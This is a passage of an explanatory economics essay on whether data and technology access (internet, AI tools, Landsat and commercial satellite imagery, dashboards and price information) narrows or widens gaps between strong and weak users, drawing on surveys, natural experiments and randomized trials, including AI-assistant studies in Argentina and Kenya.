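The gap began to open in 1996, just after businesses started to invest in the internet, which is some evidence that the internet caused it. But the rest of the technology boom happened in the same years and benefited many of the same cities, so the timing can't show which one caused the gap. The wage figures are also county averages, so they don't show which workers or firms gained.

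*The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, in Communications of the ACM, offers three explanations. Big cities had better infrastructure and more firms able to invest, new technology may raise the pay of skilled workers most, and city employers could more easily find programmers with the right skills. The data can't separate these explanations. The article also points out that the internet lets a firm in rural Iowa reach customers on Wall Street, but it also lets Wall Street banks reach investors in Iowa. Distance had given local firms some protection, and a cheap tool for overcoming it helped their stronger competitors too.

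### Who uses AI, and who says so

Large firms still use AI more than small ones. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the results through the October 22, 2026 release. The share using AI was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, 27.9% among those with 50 to 99 and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI in May.

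The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that large firms typically adopt AI at twice the rate of small ones. The most productive firms adopt it at nearly twice the rate of the least productive, and the OECD warns that this could widen the gap between them.

But well-run firms may adopt AI first. This could also explain why *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that firms using AI in more parts of the business performed better commercially, since successful firms have more money and time for experiments. However, more productive firms do not always adopt AI first. In the factory data, plants that were more productive in 2019 used, if anything, slightly less AI in 2021.

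Adoption figures also depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms said they used AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Some employees use a chatbot without their employer adopting it, and a large firm with thousands of users counts only once in a survey of firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, with higher rates at younger and more productive firms.

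Rewording a survey question can change the measured rate of AI use more than a year of real growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used to produce goods or services, and the rate for the largest firms was about 13% that September. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and by May 2026 the rate was 37%. Payment records don't depend on question wording. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. But payment records don't show how much anyone uses the product, and they omit firms whose staff use free accounts.

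Many more firms report using AI than report benefiting from it. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, although they expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

Executives can see what their firms spend on AI, but they can only guess how the firms would have done without it. Managers who championed AI may also judge it too generously. Better records would help correct that bias, but they would not remove the differences that existed between adopters and non-adopters from the start. A randomized trial can compare groups that start out more alike. A later trial of this kind taught some startups, but not others, where to use AI.

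## Natural experiments with satellite imagery

Clouds and broken tape recorders once delayed satellite maps for some parts of the world, more or less at random. Researchers used these delays to study who gains when a government sells satellite images at a price almost anyone can pay. Others studied images that a private company sold to rich investors. The cheap government images helped weaker users catch up in relative terms, while the expensive private ones put small investors at a greater disadvantage.

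### Landsat and the search for gold

In 1972 NASA launched Landsat, now the longest-running program of satellite images of the Earth. Anyone in any country could order an image, for about $10 for a small negative to $50 for a large color print. NASA designed the program for agriculture, but each image covered an area 185 kilometers across, wide enough for geologists to see long faults in the Earth's crust that they had missed from the ground. Gold often lies along such faults.

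*The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj, 2022) examined whether the satellite images helped companies find gold, and which companies benefited. An earlier version, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), gives more detail. The mining industry divides explorers into seniors, which fund exploration from mine revenue, and juniors, small companies with little or no revenue that raise money from investors. Seniors could already afford aerial surveys. Juniors often relied on public records and on what their founders happened to know.

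Nagaraj divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each the size of one Landsat image. Some blocks had a clear image within months of the launch, while others had none for years. The satellites' tape recorders tended to wear out early, and an image is usually useless to geologists if clouds cover more than 30% of it. Former program managers also said they had kept planners away from private companies to avoid favoring any of them.

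Blocks with early images had slightly more promising geology, so a simple comparison between blocks would be misleading. Nagaraj measured how discoveries changed in each block after its first clear image, then subtracted the change over the same years in blocks that were still waiting for one. Suppose discoveries rise from 2 to 6 per thousand blocks with images, and from 2 to 4 per thousand blocks without them. Something other than images, such as a higher gold price, must have caused the rise of 2 in the second group, which leaves a rise of 2 in the first group that the images could explain.

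In a database of 740 significant discoveries between 1950 and 1990, a clear image nearly doubled the rate of discovery. The increase appeared about seven years after the image, roughly how long exploration takes. The two groups of blocks had followed similar trends beforehand. The managers had prioritized coverage of the United States, but the effect also held elsewhere. A second method, based only on how cloudy each block usually is, suggests about a sixfold increase, but Nagaraj relies on the smaller estimate.

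### Why small explorers gained more

Juniors' share of discoveries rose from about 10% to 25%, so the ratio of senior to junior discoveries fell from nine to one to three to one. But seniors made about three-quarters of the additional discoveries, so the absolute gap widened. The shared tool in the earlier worked example had the same effect on the two firms.

Nagaraj argues that a public map matters most to companies that could not afford to explore without it. In an example from his model, a site with gold is worth 100, and one site in ten has gold, so exploring a site is worth 10 on average. A company that can explore for 5 goes ahead, and one that would have to spend 20 does not. A public map reveals promising signs at a tenth of the sites, where the chance of gold is 28%. Exploring one of these is worth 28 on average, so the high-cost companies explore them too. At the other sites the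 chance falls to 8%, which is still enough for the low-cost companies.

The map therefore changes only the decisions of high-cost companies. Suppose juniors and seniors are equal in number, and a fifth of the seniors but only a twentieth of the juniors have low costs. The map then raises the juniors' share of discoveries from 20% to about 43%.

Some juniors found gold in joint ventures with large companies, which may have supplied money or expertise. When Nagaraj counted every joint venture as a senior's discovery, the increase for juniors was still about 4.6 times their earlier rate of discovery, compared with 1.7 times for seniors. The main result therefore doesn't depend on juniors with large partners.

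However, a junior company that finds a large deposit will often need a partner or a buyer to profit from it, because early prospecting costs about $2 million a year per project, while building a mine can cost more than $1.5 billion. The partner or buyer may keep much of the gain, as Teece's theory of complementary assets would predict. The study counts discoveries but doesn't measure how companies divided the proceeds.

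The gains also depended on local institutions. Nagaraj ranked regions using a 2014 survey in which mining managers rated property rights, regulation and other local conditions. In the best third of regions, juniors' rate of discovery rose by nearly 16 times its earlier level, and seniors' rose by 6.6 times. In the worst third, seniors' rate rose slightly and juniors' fell, possibly because juniors moved their search to better-governed places. Secure property rights are a complementary asset that a small company can't supply for itself. But the survey was done decades after the discoveries, and some regions may have improved their mining laws because companies had found gold there.

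### Cheaper images and poorer scientists

Landsat images became expensive in 1985, when the US government transferred the program to a private company that charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the government took the program back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share images for free. A typical study of changes in three places needs at least six images, so its minimum cost fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

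*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examined about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. The number per year grew quickly before 1985, stopped growing while a company ran the program, and grew quickly again after 1995. Publications in earth and environmental science as a whole showed no such jump in 1995.

Nagaraj and colleagues again used the gaps that clouds and technical faults left in the archive, this time to separate the effect of access from other changes. Cheaper access should matter more for places with many good images than for places with few. After 1995, the number of papers about the well-covered places rose about threefold relative to the others.

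Most of the growth came from researchers with fewer resources. Universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world increased their output more than the top 50 did, and scientists in many parts of Africa, South America and Eastern Europe published with Landsat data for the first time. Newcomers also tended to study places closer to home. One group in China used the images to study how a disease carried by freshwater snails spread in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored.

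The evidence that access caused the overall growth is stronger than the evidence about who benefited. Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates of where new research took place descriptive, and science was expanding in China and several other countries at the time for many reasons. They also measured publications, and a scientist at a lower-ranked university may have published more without gaining a better chance at a job or a grant.

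Landsat images became free in 2008. According to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*, their use then grew exponentially. But users still need someone who can interpret the images. *Experts and end users discuss best practices and obstacles* reports on a workshop about low-cost air-quality sensors, where most participants said a lack of technical knowledge or computing capacity was the main barrier to combining sensor readings with satellite data. Scientists in wealthy countries do most of the research that combines the two, even when it concerns poorer countries. Some programs avoid this barrier by sending people a finished result, such as an alert that someone is clearing a nearby forest.

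### Counting cars from space

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over his stores and count the cars in their parking lots. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling investors similar counts made from satellite images. The price was negotiable but usually came to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and buyers also had to pay for the staff and systems to use the data. The typical customers were hedge funds, which invest on behalf of wealthy people and institutions.

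Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, obtained car counts for 44 large American retailers from 2011 to 2017, covering more than 67,000 stores. For each retailer and quarter, they divided the number of cars by the number of parking spaces and compared the result with that of the same stores a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2016, for example, cars filled 26.4% of the spaces at Target stores, down from 26.9%.

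These changes helped predict sales. A fall in parking was almost three times as informative as a rise of the same size. An investor with the data could buy shares in the 25% of retailers whose lots had filled up most and bet against the 25% whose lots had emptied most. Over the three days around the companies' earnings reports, the first group returned 1.66 percentage points more than comparable stocks and the second group 3.10 points less. The two bets together earned 4.76%, or 4.73% after the cost of borrowing shares.

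Investors bet against a stock by short selling. For example, they might borrow a share, sell it for $100, and buy it back for $97 after bad news, keeping $3 minus a fee. Katona and colleagues found that short selling of retailers with emptier parking lots rose sharply in the five trading days before an earnings report. Over the same days, individual investors bought more of these shares than they sold.

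Short sellers might always have targeted retailers with emptying parking lots, so the researchers compared trading before and after satellite coverage began, both at the 44 covered retailers and at similar competitors without coverage. At the covered retailers, short sellers became better at anticipating bad news, while individuals' trades, especially their purchases, became less informed. A one-standard-deviation increase in individuals' net buying before a report was associated with a 2.6% lower return, relative to the competitors. Individuals' trades at the competitors became better informed over the same years, so the satellite data seems to have offset an improvement that would otherwise have occurred.

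The covered stocks also became more expensive to trade. In the weeks before earnings reports, the effective spread, a measure of how much more buyers pay than sellers receive, rose by 19%. Spreads usually widen when traders worry that the other side knows more than they do. The effect was strongest for smaller, younger and more volatile retailers, whose results are harder to predict by other means. Everyone who trades these shares bears this cost, whether or not they know about the satellite data.

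This comparison is weaker than the one based on clouds, because RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover. The covered and uncovered retailers followed similar trends beforehand, but other private data, such as credit card records, may have covered some of the retailers that RS Metrics did not. The method for identifying individuals' trades is also unreliable. It missed 65% of them in one test by other researchers, although the result held up when Katona and colleagues tried alternative methods. They caution that short sellers' profits did not necessarily come directly from individuals, since large investors without the data could also have lost money to them.

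### What made the difference

The studies of gold and parking lots differ in several ways besides price.

| | Landsat and gold | Parking-lot counts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 to $50 per image | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| Processing | Geologists study each image | Software and analysts count cars at thousands of stores |
| What strong users already had | Aerial surveys | Nothing comparable on that scale |
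| One user's gain | Often leaves other deposits to find | Is often another investor's loss |
| Who has the data | Anyone who orders it | A few investors |

Two studies can't show how much each difference contributed. Comparing Landsat use before and after 1995 comes closer to isolating the effect of price and sharing rules, because the satellites and the archive stayed largely the same. The comparison suggests that access terms can have a large effect by themselves, at least where users are not competing for the same reward.

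When people compete, what their rivals know matters as much as what they know themselves. An individual who bought shares in retailers in 2016 had the same information as before, or more, but was now more likely to be trading with someone who had counted the cars. Competition can also reduce the benefit of a map in gold exploration. In one version of Nagaraj's model, several companies can explore the same site but only one gets the gold. A public map leads to more discoveries when there are many sites for each company, but when there are few, companies may crowd into the most promising ones and total discoveries can fall.

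The data's value also depends on how many people have it. If everyone could see the parking counts, investors would sell shares in a struggling retailer before its earnings report, and the price would already be lower when an individual came to buy. Individuals could then benefit from the data without looking at it. Katona and colleagues found no such improvement on average, but about three years after coverage began, prices began to reflect more of the news before the reports, which they attribute to wider use of such data. But a seller may earn more by keeping the data scarce, as in Groh's model.

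Cheaper image analysis would not necessarily help small investors either. Investors can now use AI to analyze images, but a small investor would still have to pay for the images, and a hedge fund can use the same AI on data that only it has bought.

### When access can be withdrawn

A user who depends on someone else's satellites can suddenly lose access to their images. During its war with Russia, Ukraine received images from the American company Maxar through an online portal that the US government paid for. On March 6, 2025, after the United States had stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, the US agency responsible for the portal suspended Ukraine's access (Seyler, 2025, ABC News). Maxar said in a statement published by Arab News that each customer, in this case the US government, decides how to use and share the data it buys.

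Access began to return on March 12, according to Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The day before, the United States had lifted its restrictions on military aid at the end of talks with Ukraine. The suspension lasted less than a week, but it came while Washington was pressing Ukraine to negotiate. The images had strengthened Ukraine against Russia, but they had also given the United States leverage over Ukraine because it could withhold them.

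Restrictions affected a much wider group of users in 2026, when Planet Labs, another American satellite company, limited access to its images of the region during the American and Israeli war with Iran. In early July it reopened about 250,000 images taken since March 9, which showed damage to nearly 800 Iranian military sites, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Kener, 2026). In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) described a *New York Times* report that the Trump administration was again pressing commercial companies to withhold detailed images of conflict zones, particularly in the Middle East.

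The headline of that article attributes the pressure to a wish to hide the effects of American strikes. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) instead attributes it to fears among American officials and members of Congress that Iran was using the images to aim at US bases. Both could be true, because images clear enough to guide a missile would also let reporters check what American strikes hit.

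The restrictions affect journalists and aid groups more than governments, which have more alternatives. The US military has its own satellites, and Iran may be able to get images from companies or governments outside American control. Images released four months late can still help journalists and aid groups document the damage, but can't help them decide where to send an ambulance.

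## Field experiments that handed data to officials, villages and small firms

Data can go unused even when it is freely available. Satellite alerts of forest clearing in the Peruvian Amazon are available online, and anyone with a phone can find out what a nail salon charges. In several field experiments, researchers gave such information to randomly chosen legislators, villages or businesses and compared them with others that had to find it themselves. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the results help to show what users need besides access to data.

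### Poll results for state legislators

White House memos show how presidents hoped to use polls, but not whether the polls changed any decisions. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether polling results affect legislators' votes in New Mexico, where the governor had proposed several spending measures for a special session in the summer of 2008. They surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results from their own districts. In 2011, they reported that the legislators who received results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

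New Mexico paid its legislators no salary and gave them few staff, so most could not have commissioned such a poll and relied instead on letters, calls and conversations. The survey covered about 150 people in each of the 70 House districts, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, but even a poll this rough was apparently an improvement. The legislators needed nothing else to act on the results because each already had a vote.

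The legislature has only 112 members, so the sample was small. The letters may also have made legislators feel that their votes were being watched. Legislators also talk to one another, and if some shared their results with colleagues in the comparison group, the two groups would vote more alike and the trial would understate the effect. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, allowed for such sharing and estimated a total effect nearly twice as large. But Coppock's correction (2016) reported that a coding error had made some of the published results wrong, so the larger figure is unreliable.

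*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2021) reports a later pair of trials that were much less successful. The researchers invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, drawn from a large 2016 academic survey. According to a summary by PoliSciData, 11% of offices looked at it in the first trial and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no better afterward at judging what their constituents thought.

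The low uptake is the firmer of these findings. If 11% of the invited offices opened the dashboard and each became 20 percentage points more accurate, average accuracy across all invited offices would rise by only about 2 points, which is hard to detect. Comparing the offices that looked with those that didn't loses the benefit of the lottery, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

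The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about proposals that were coming to a vote. The dashboard covered many issues, and legislators had to search for the ones that mattered to them. Some may have had little reason to do so, for example if they cared more about primary voters or donors than about the average constituent. The trials also measured different outcomes, votes in New Mexico and beliefs in the dashboard trial, so their results don't contradict each other.

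### Satellite alerts and paid patrols in the Amazon

Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, studied a program in Peru that combined deforestation alerts with a lot of practical help. The alerts came from Global Forest Watch, a free online service that flags places where satellites detect tree cover loss. Slough and colleagues note that such alerts rarely reach the people most affected in time to stop the clearing.

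A lottery assigned 39 of 76 Indigenous communities to a program in which residents trained as forest monitors and received monthly alerts through a phone app. The program paid them to investigate the alerts and patrol other areas. They reported their findings to the community, which decided whether to deal with the culprits itself or inform the state. Scientific American reports that the culprits were often outsiders who came to log, farm or grow coca.

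In the first year, the average community in the program lost 8.4 hectares less forest than the average comparison community, a reduction of 52%. In the second year the reduction was 21%, according to the Rainforest Foundation (2021), a charity that works with Indigenous communities. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 76 communities, and Slough and colleagues could not rule out that the program had no effect in either year. The reduction was concentrated in the communities that faced the greatest threat, which is where one would expect a real effect.

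The trial cannot separate the effect of the alerts from that of the training and pay, because every community in the program got all three. Separating them would have required two more groups, one with alerts alone and one with paid patrols alone. But the comparison communities could already look up the alerts for free, which suggests that the program mainly helped by delivering them and giving people the means to respond. The comparison communities also had their own patrols, as Eos' *Indigenous Peoples Harness Space Technology to Stop Deforestation* points out, but these were unpaid, and residents were tempted to leave the work to others. In surveys, people in the program communities described the paid monitors as a new kind of authority over the forest.

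Paid patrols might therefore have saved some forest without any satellite data, especially since the monitors also checked places without alerts. The alerts probably made the patrols more efficient by directing them to recent clearings, but a program that supplied only alerts would not have paid anyone to patrol.

### A dashboard for eBay sellers

The largest of these trials offered a tool to businesses of very different sizes. In 2016 eBay introduced Seller Hub, a free dashboard with graphs of a seller's sales, the number of people who saw and clicked on each listing, and customers' feedback. Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak (2023), in *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven*, followed 184,222 American sellers who had each sold at least $10,000 of goods the year before. eBay emailed invitations in seven waves between May and August, assigning sellers to waves by the last two digits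 of a scrambled user ID, which made the assignment effectively random.

An invitation raised weekly sales by an average of 3.6%, although only about a quarter of sellers took it up during the study. The effect grew from around 3% in the first three weeks to between 6% and 8% from the sixth week on. Sellers sold more items and did not raise their average prices.

The effect on those who used the dashboard is less certain. The dashboard would have had to raise its users' sales by about 12.5% to account for the whole average gain. Bar-Gill and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit because many sellers already had analytics tools from other companies, and the email may have reminded some of them to use those. Among sellers who signed up within a week, they estimate a gain of 3.7%.

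They also estimated the effects for sellers of different sizes.

| Annual sales on eBay | Sellers | Increase in use of the dashboard | Effect of the invitation on sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 to $120,000 | 165,273 | 29 points | +3% |
| $120,000 to $1 million | 17,814 | 36 points | +4% |
| Over $1 million | 1,135 | 39 points | No clear effect |

Larger sellers were more likely to take up the free tool. The ratio of small sellers' sales to medium-sized sellers' sales hardly changed, but the gap in dollars grew. A 3% gain is worth about $900 a year to a seller with sales of $31,000, which is typical of the smallest group, while a 4% gain is worth $20,000 to one with sales of $500,000. The largest sellers may have gained little because they already had better tools. But there were so few of them that the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 18%, so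 the trial can't show whether smaller sellers caught up with them.

Sellers who paid more attention to the data seemed to gain more from it. Among those who signed up within a week, the dashboard raised sales by 2.5% in weeks when they did not open its detailed performance reports, and by a further 1.4% for each time they did. Bar-Gill and colleagues attribute over a third of the benefit to active monitoring, which is true for a seller who opens the reports once a week. At the average of 0.64 times a week, the share is about a quarter. Sellers were not randomly assigned to read the reports, and they may have checked them more often when business was good.

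### Prices that salons could have looked up

A nail salon can learn its nine nearest competitors' prices with less than nine minutes of phone calls. Kim (2020), in *The Value of Competitor Information*, tested whether salons would benefit from being given those prices. In 2018, representatives of the review website Yelp visited 3,218 salons in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area to explain the site's free services. They also gave a randomly chosen half of the salons a postcard comparing the salon's price for a regular manicure with those of its nine nearest competitors.

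Before handing over the card, the representatives asked each salon who its main competitors were and what they charged. About 46% of salons could not name any competitors, and 58% could not give competitors' prices. Salons in crowded markets did only slightly better.

In the months after the visit, about 17% of salons without the card were charging a different price from before. The card raised that share by 3 percentage points. Sorensen (2020) observes in *Comments on The Value of Competitor Information* that 80% of the salons that received the card did not change their prices. Those that did tended to move their prices closer to their competitors', and the salons whose prices had been most out of line with their quality responded most. On Yelp, salons with the card received about 15% more calls, page views and requests for directions. Kim had no sales figures at that point, and the salons'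 appointment books gave only weak evidence that they had become busier.

Kim found no sign that the card was useful only to managers who were already good at pricing. About 10% of salons offered discounts at quiet times, which suggests they had thought about how demand varies. These salons hardly responded to the card, and the effect came from the rest.

Interviews at other salons suggest why so few managers had looked up the prices themselves. Most said they already knew what their competitors charged, but then could not name the prices. One realized they had last checked about ten years earlier. Kim then ran a second trial at the salons that had not received a card. Data collectors offered some managers the free price comparison immediately and others only after a short quiz about nearby salons. In early results, managers who took the quiz first were more interested in the comparison, and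 Kim's published article (2025) likewise concludes that inattention may explain managers' lack of knowledge.

In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, these managers had the implementation skill to call nine salons but lacked the opportunity judgment to see that the calls were worth making. An AI agent could now make the calls every month, but someone would still have to think of asking it to.

### Seeing the data and being able to act on it

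The trials differ in how the data reached people and in what they could do with it.

| Recipients | How many saw the data | What they could do | Help provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico legislators | Researchers sent it to all of them | Vote | None |
| Legislators invited to a dashboard | 11% in one trial, 2.3% in the other | Nothing specific at that moment | None beyond the invitation |
| Peruvian communities | Monitors received it monthly | Confront intruders or call the state | Training and pay |
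| eBay sellers | About a quarter signed up | Change listings and service | Built into their usual selling tools |
| Nail salons | Yelp delivered it in person | Change prices | A short explanation |

The dashboard for legislators was the only one of the five that had no measurable effect, and the fewest people opened it. eBay sellers who signed up early visited their dashboard's landing page, which shows summary figures next to orders and messages, about 25 times a week. They opened the detailed reports less than once a week. This suggests that delivery matters because people will see data placed where they already work, but few go looking for it.

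Attention is therefore a complementary asset too, and large organizations can buy it by hiring an analyst to look at the data. For a small organization, receiving the right figures at the right time may be a cheap substitute. How much other help people need seems to depend on how hard it is to act on the figures. A salon can change its price list in minutes, while a forest monitor may have to give up days of work and face hostile loggers. But these comparisons are between very different trials, none of which randomly assigned delivery, authority or help, so they can't show how much each one contributes.

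### Gains at whose expense?

The eBay trial was the only one in which researchers gave the same tool to much stronger rivals, and it had too few large sellers to show who gained most. The trials therefore measure how much weaker users gain, but they don't measure whether those users gain power over stronger ones.

Some of the gains may also have come from taking customers from competitors who didn't yet have the data. Suppose two salons on the same street have 100 customers each, and one uses its postcard to win 15 from the other. The trial would record a difference of 30 customers, although the street has no more customers than before. If both salons had the card, the difference might disappear. Kim found little evidence that salons without cards lost business, but expects that customers taken from rivals account for at least part of the gain.

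The same could be true on eBay. The dashboard raised sales by about 15% for sellers of fairly standardized goods, such as books and car parts, but by only about 1% for sellers of things like clothes and antiques. Buyers can easily switch between sellers of the same book, so the early users may have taken sales from sellers who were still waiting for an invitation. The comparison ended by August, once every seller had an invitation.

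Customers can also lose. Salons that received the card were more likely to raise prices than to cut them, and their average price rose about 2%, or 30 cents. Kim suggests that as data on competitors becomes easier to get, more firms may align their decisions with one another.

The Peruvian trial comes closest to measuring power, because a community that keeps outsiders from clearing its land has prevailed over an opponent. But opponents can adapt. Loggers may have learned to avoid the patrols, which would explain the smaller reduction in the second year, though the estimates are too imprecise to tell.

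## Randomized trials of AI assistants

Users of a dashboard or a price list have to work out for themselves what the figures mean and what to do about them. An AI assistant can help with both, so it might supply some of the attention and skill that eBay sellers and legislators had to provide themselves. AI assistants have mostly helped weaker performers more when researchers set everyone the same task, but the results look quite different when people use them to run a business.

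### Where the equalizing result came from

The idea that AI narrows gaps comes largely from three 2023 studies. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports that there was almost no rigorous field evidence at the time on how AI affected professionals' work.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and reports. Everyone did one task unaided, and randomly chosen participants could then use ChatGPT for a second. ChatGPT raised the quality of the work by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by about 0.83 standard deviations. People who had done badly on the first task improved most. Scores among those with ChatGPT moved closer together, partly because about two-thirds of them said they submitted its text without editing it.

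Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant. During customer chats, the assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The gain was 30% to 34% for novices and less skilled agents, while the most experienced ones became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

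*Generative AI at work* studied a staggered rollout in which access was not randomized. According to seiroito's notes on the study, team managers chose which agents got the assistant and when, so the early users may have differed from the rest. However, the two groups had followed similar trends before the assistant arrived. The assistant had been trained on past chats, including those of the company's best agents, so it gave novices some of the experienced agents' knowledge. That would explain why agents who already had this knowledge gained so little. The assistant also made the knowledge less scarce, much as polls had done with the unions' knowledge of workers.

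In the third study, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, using it raised the quality of work by about 43% among consultants who scored in the lower half of an initial test and 17% among those in the upper half. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed in relative terms. It almost certainly narrowed in absolute terms too, since it could have grown only if the upper half had started with scores more than two and a half times as high. On another task, which the researchers designed so that the AI would get it wrong, consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

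Each of these studies compared people in a single occupation, most of whom an employer had already selected for similar abilities. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* points out that many people nonetheless took the results as evidence that AI will reduce economic inequality.

### The same problem with and without a degree

Guillermo Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* to compare people with very different schooling. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a higher degree, if any, while the more educated group had completed more than half.

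Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, using clues in a short report with text, a chart and a table. Better replies could earn them up to about $18 in gift cards. Only some participants, chosen at random, could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

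The table shows the average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group's score without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it, so access mattered more than education on this task. If only the more educated group had had access to AI, the gap between the groups would have grown from 0.55 to 1.38 instead of shrinking to 0.14. The trial put the assistant on participants' screens, and 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated used it.

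Cruces and colleagues used an AI model to grade the replies. To check its scores, two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their grades largely matched the model's. About 13% of the people who were supposed to work without AI seem to have used it anyway, which would make the estimated gains slightly too small.

The researchers had also loaded the boss's report into the assistant in advance. In an ordinary job, someone would first have to notice the problem and find the right report. The trial therefore measured how far AI can replace implementation skill, with most of the opportunity judgment already done.

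After the task, participants had to explain the cause of the problem again and answer two questions about it without the assistant. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who had not, and among less educated people, those who had used it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among AI users, however, the more educated were again ahead, by 0.20 standard deviations.

People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they put in much effort. In the follow-up, they did much better only if they had also worked hard on the task. This fits Aouad and colleagues' model, in which people who leave the work to AI stop building skill. But the follow-up came immediately after the task, and participants chose how hard to work, so the trial can't show what happens to skills over months of use.

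The chat records help explain why some of the gap remained. More educated people wrote more detailed instructions and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better.

### When stronger users gained more

In the university debating trial, stronger debaters gained more than weaker ones from preparing with AI. Esade's *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?* describes the trial, which the economist Toni Roldán ran over three days at two Spanish institutions. Roldán suggests that AI favors high performers when a task involves complex interaction with other people. Debaters can't just read out the AI's text, because their next argument depends on what the opponent has just said. Debates also have winners, so this trial comes closer to measuring contest share than a trial in which researchers grade memos.

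Google DeepMind similarly reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor in schools raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most. Perhaps explanations are more useful to students who already understand the previous step, unlike finished answers, which are useful to anyone who can copy them.

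Even when AI could help everyone equally, people may choose to use it differently. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,000 players on the chess website Lichess over more than five years. After a game, players can ask a chess program to check every move and show them better ones. The feature is free, but only 29% of players used it for any of their first 50 games.

Players who used the feedback feature improved faster. But Riedl and Bogert estimate that this was because those players were more motivated, and that the feedback itself did not help the average player. Stronger players used the feature more often and more productively, so Riedl and Bogert conclude that it widens the gap in skill.

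This conclusion is less secure than those of the trials, because it depends on how well the researchers adjusted for motivation. They also used 42 updates to the website as natural experiments, but those are evidence that players' strategies became more alike, not that the skill gap widened. If the average effect is zero, stronger players could have gained only if others got worse, so their gains may have been small.

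Studies of software developers point to a similar difference between assigned and voluntary use. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that access to an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for less experienced developers. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) examined the everyday work of more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains went mostly to experienced ones. AI use in that study was not randomly assigned, so many factors besides AI could explain differences between experienced developers' projects and beginners' projects.

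### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI advice helps small-business owners decide which problems to work on and solve them. The trial took place in Kenya, where personal business advice is hard to get, and recruited 640 owners of businesses such as fast-food stands, poultry farms, and shops that offer printing and internet access. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

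Otis and colleagues randomly gave half of the business owners unlimited use of a WhatsApp assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other half a standard business guide. When an owner asked a question, the assistant usually gave three to five suggestions with instructions for carrying them out. It had been adapted to local conditions, so it might suggest a chama, an informal savings group, instead of venture capital to an owner who needed money. Hardly any owners seem to have used the guide, since only one mentioned it when describing changes to the business.

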